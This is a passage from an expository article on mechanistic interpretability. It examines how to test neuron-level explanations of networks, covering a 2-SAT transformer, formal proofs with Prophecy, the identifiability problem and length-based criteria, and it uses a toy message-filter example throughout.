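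The equivalence axioms compare internal states, and the replaceability axioms use forms of substitution. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known earlier analysis of a small network that does modular addition gave evidence only for individual components, so it did not test whether errors accumulate.

They applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that they had trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. For example, (x0 OR x1) AND (x1 OR NOT x2) is true when x0 is true and the others are false. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments of values. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

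The first layer collects the clauses, and the second tests assignments. Of the 512 neurons in the second layer's feed-forward block, 34 matter to the answer, and all push it towards "satisfiable". Each is active mainly on formulas that are true under certain assignments. High activation in any one of the 34 is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so the last step is close to an OR over them. This is a complete program built from neuron explanations, though for a small model and a problem whose concepts can be defined exactly.

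Palumbo and colleagues wrote the neuron explanations in two forms. The simpler form is a list of assignments joined by OR. The other is a decision tree over the assignments, which can include NOT because a neuron's activation sometimes falls when a certain assignment satisfies the formula. The table gives upper limits on the error rates at 95% confidence.

| Comparison | Decision trees | ORs only |
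|---|---|---|
| On/off states of the 34 neurons | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Network's answer with the program's neuron states put in | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Final answer of the whole program | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The OR version has higher fidelity, with at least 99.7% agreement against 98.7%, but it is clearly worse at predicting the states of the neurons. Its fidelity is probably higher because an OR over neurons that together cover all 32 assignments is a correct method for 2-SAT. Such a program disagrees with the model only on the few formulas that the model gets wrong. Choosing by fidelity alone would therefore have led to the less accurate description of the neurons.

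The individual explanations are more accurate than the 18.2% error rate suggests, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as an error for the whole formula. If the errors were independent, each neuron's explanation would be wrong on about 0.6% of formulas.

The program passed the replacement test only after the researchers gave each neuron it counted as active an activation of 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. Without this change, the program's states changed the model's answer on up to 24.9% of formulas for the decision trees and 13.5% for the ORs. The model therefore depends on how strongly its neurons are active as well as on which ones are active, and the OR only approximates the model's last step.

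Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and the shop's wrong program, "n1 AND NOT n3", supports their caution. The axioms apply to inputs from a given distribution. On the shop's data, the program matches the verdict after every step, and the filter's answers stay the same if n2 is held at 0 while the program supplies n1 and n3. The program would therefore pass all four axioms, and only a swap or another intervention that separates n1 from n2 would reveal the error.

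### What a formal proof covers

Testing covers only the inputs that a researcher tries. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that can sometimes prove a rule for a whole region of inputs. The tool records the neurons' activations in one layer and fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from them. Each path that leads to a single output becomes a rule, made up of conditions that must all hold, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6". A solver called Marabou then searches for an input that meets the conditions but gets a different output. If it can show that none exists, this proves the rule.

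The researchers tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. A rule for the digit 5 had 12 conditions and covered 78% of the correctly classified fives in the test set, with no false positives. The solver proved the rule in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2 over an earlier layer covered only 18% of the twos. The solver proved that no input in that rule's region would get a label from 4 to 9, but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

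The proved rule explains little about how the network works. Its conditions apply to a layer of ten neurons, which seem to be the scores of the ten digits. They require the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6, the score for 9 to be at most 2,664, and all the others to be below 1,800. These conditions almost state that 5 has the highest score. The solver had to rule out only 9, because the conditions already put the other scores below the score for 5.

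A proof also applies only within a box, meaning a range of values for each pixel and each neuron in the layer. Prophecy sets each range from the lowest and highest values among the training images that satisfy the rule. The proof covers every combination of values inside these ranges, including a huge number of images outside the training set, but it does not cover a five with one pixel outside its range. When the solver fails on the whole box, Prophecy narrows it to the activations of one supporting image and finally to that image itself, where the proof always succeeds. An auditor should therefore check how large the region was when a rule is reported as "proved".

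A wrong program can even pass the test if the box excludes the inputs it gets wrong. In the shop's data, n2 is off whenever n1 is off, so the box for the rule "no flag if n1 is off" holds n2 at 0. A solver would prove the rule inside that box, but an angry message without a refund request lies outside the box and breaks the rule. The rule "flag if n1 is on and n3 is off" is true for any value of n2, because the score is then at least 1. Proving that rule does not rule out other reasons for a flag.

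Rules over many neurons need careful testing when there is no proof that they hold. Gopinath and colleagues also used Prophecy to predict whether CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, would classify pictures of cars and trucks correctly. The decision tree was trained on fewer than 500 images, with 263,168 activations available as inputs. A rule for predicting correct answers was right on every training image it covered, but its precision on the test images was 67%. The published figures imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, so always predicting "correct" would also be right 67% of the time.

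### Several programs that pass the same tests

Even if a program passes every test, other programs may pass too. Researchers call this the identifiability problem, after the question in statistics of whether data can determine a single set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to try nearly every explanation. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

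They first looked for parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each part, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates that fits the activations, and found 536 on average. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two different formulas for XOR and looking for neurons whose activations could represent the steps of each formula. Both formulas could be matched to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, in a total of 159 ways.

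As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from parts of the network, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between a formula and neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks.

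Larger networks have the same problem. In an image classifier for the digits 0 and 1, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In 17 of Yavuz's 28 cases, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. A program based on either set alone would pass a test that changes only the neurons in that set. Yavuz found the alternatives by testing all 4,096 subsets of the program's 12 neurons, which is practical at that size.

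Some of the freedom comes from the translation between network and program. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a complicated enough translation can match any network to any algorithm. In an experiment, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of naming an object's recipient, using language models with random weights. Programs built from neurons are less vulnerable to this problem because the translation is one threshold per neuron, which the program's author sets before the test. But Méloux and colleagues also used simple translations and still found thousands of explanations. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network is an easy way to judge how strongly a passing score supports the program.

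One reply is that several explanations are acceptable if each serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is a good defence of a program that only has to predict verdicts, though it is weaker for someone who wants to edit the network. On the shop's data, "n1 AND NOT n3" and "n2 AND NOT n3" predict equally well. But if a person follows the first and sets n1's weight to zero to stop all flags, the angry refund requests will still get flagged.

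Others think the network does implement one particular algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's internal computation is itself the explanation researchers should extract, and that it is unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) objects that recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out, and the existence of such evidence is in question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests a middle position. Its circuits implement the same function with different components, so evidence may settle the high-level steps even where it doesn't settle the list of neurons.

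A third group of researchers would choose by length. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the principle that the best description of some data has the shortest total length:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it still needs

They set a limit on the error and take the shortest explanation that stays within it, so a short explanation cannot make up for many corrections. The limit applies to each component the explanation covers, as well as to the final output. They also give a rule for changing the units of an explanation, for example from neurons to sparse latents. The change is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the parts and their connections by at least as much as it increases the difficulty of interpreting them.

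Preferring shorter programs can select a wrong one if the error limit covers only ordinary inputs. On the shop's data, "n1 AND NOT n3" needs no corrections and is shorter than the correct program, so the criterion would select it. Gauderis and colleagues allow researchers to measure the error on interventions too. The short program mispredicts the network when n1 is set to 0 in an angry refund request, so the criterion then selects the correct program. An author should therefore test with interventions before comparing lengths.

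There is not always a single shortest explanation. "n1 AND NOT n3" and "n2 AND NOT n3" are equally long, and the filter gives n1 and n2 the same weight, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar case, in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks. Length also depends on the reader, because a concept that an expert can express in one word may take someone else a paragraph.

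The words of a single explanation can also identify an activation without explaining it, a problem Šekrst and Geld see in natural-language autoencoders. They compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State" as descriptions of the step that leads a model from Dallas to Austin. Both pick out Texas, but only the first describes how the model gets from Dallas to its answer. A test that only checks whether the words lead back to the right activation could score them equally.

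Researchers can tell such descriptions apart by intervening on the network. When they replaced a model's "Texas" feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as the account of the step predicts. Šekrst and Geld add that the features in that experiment belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate the model, although the answer came from the model itself. They want any description of a state's function to make predictions that would visibly fail if the description were false. "Thanks cancel a complaint" predicts the filter's verdict, unlike "n1 is active when a message mentions a refund", and switching on n3 in an angry refund request tests that prediction.
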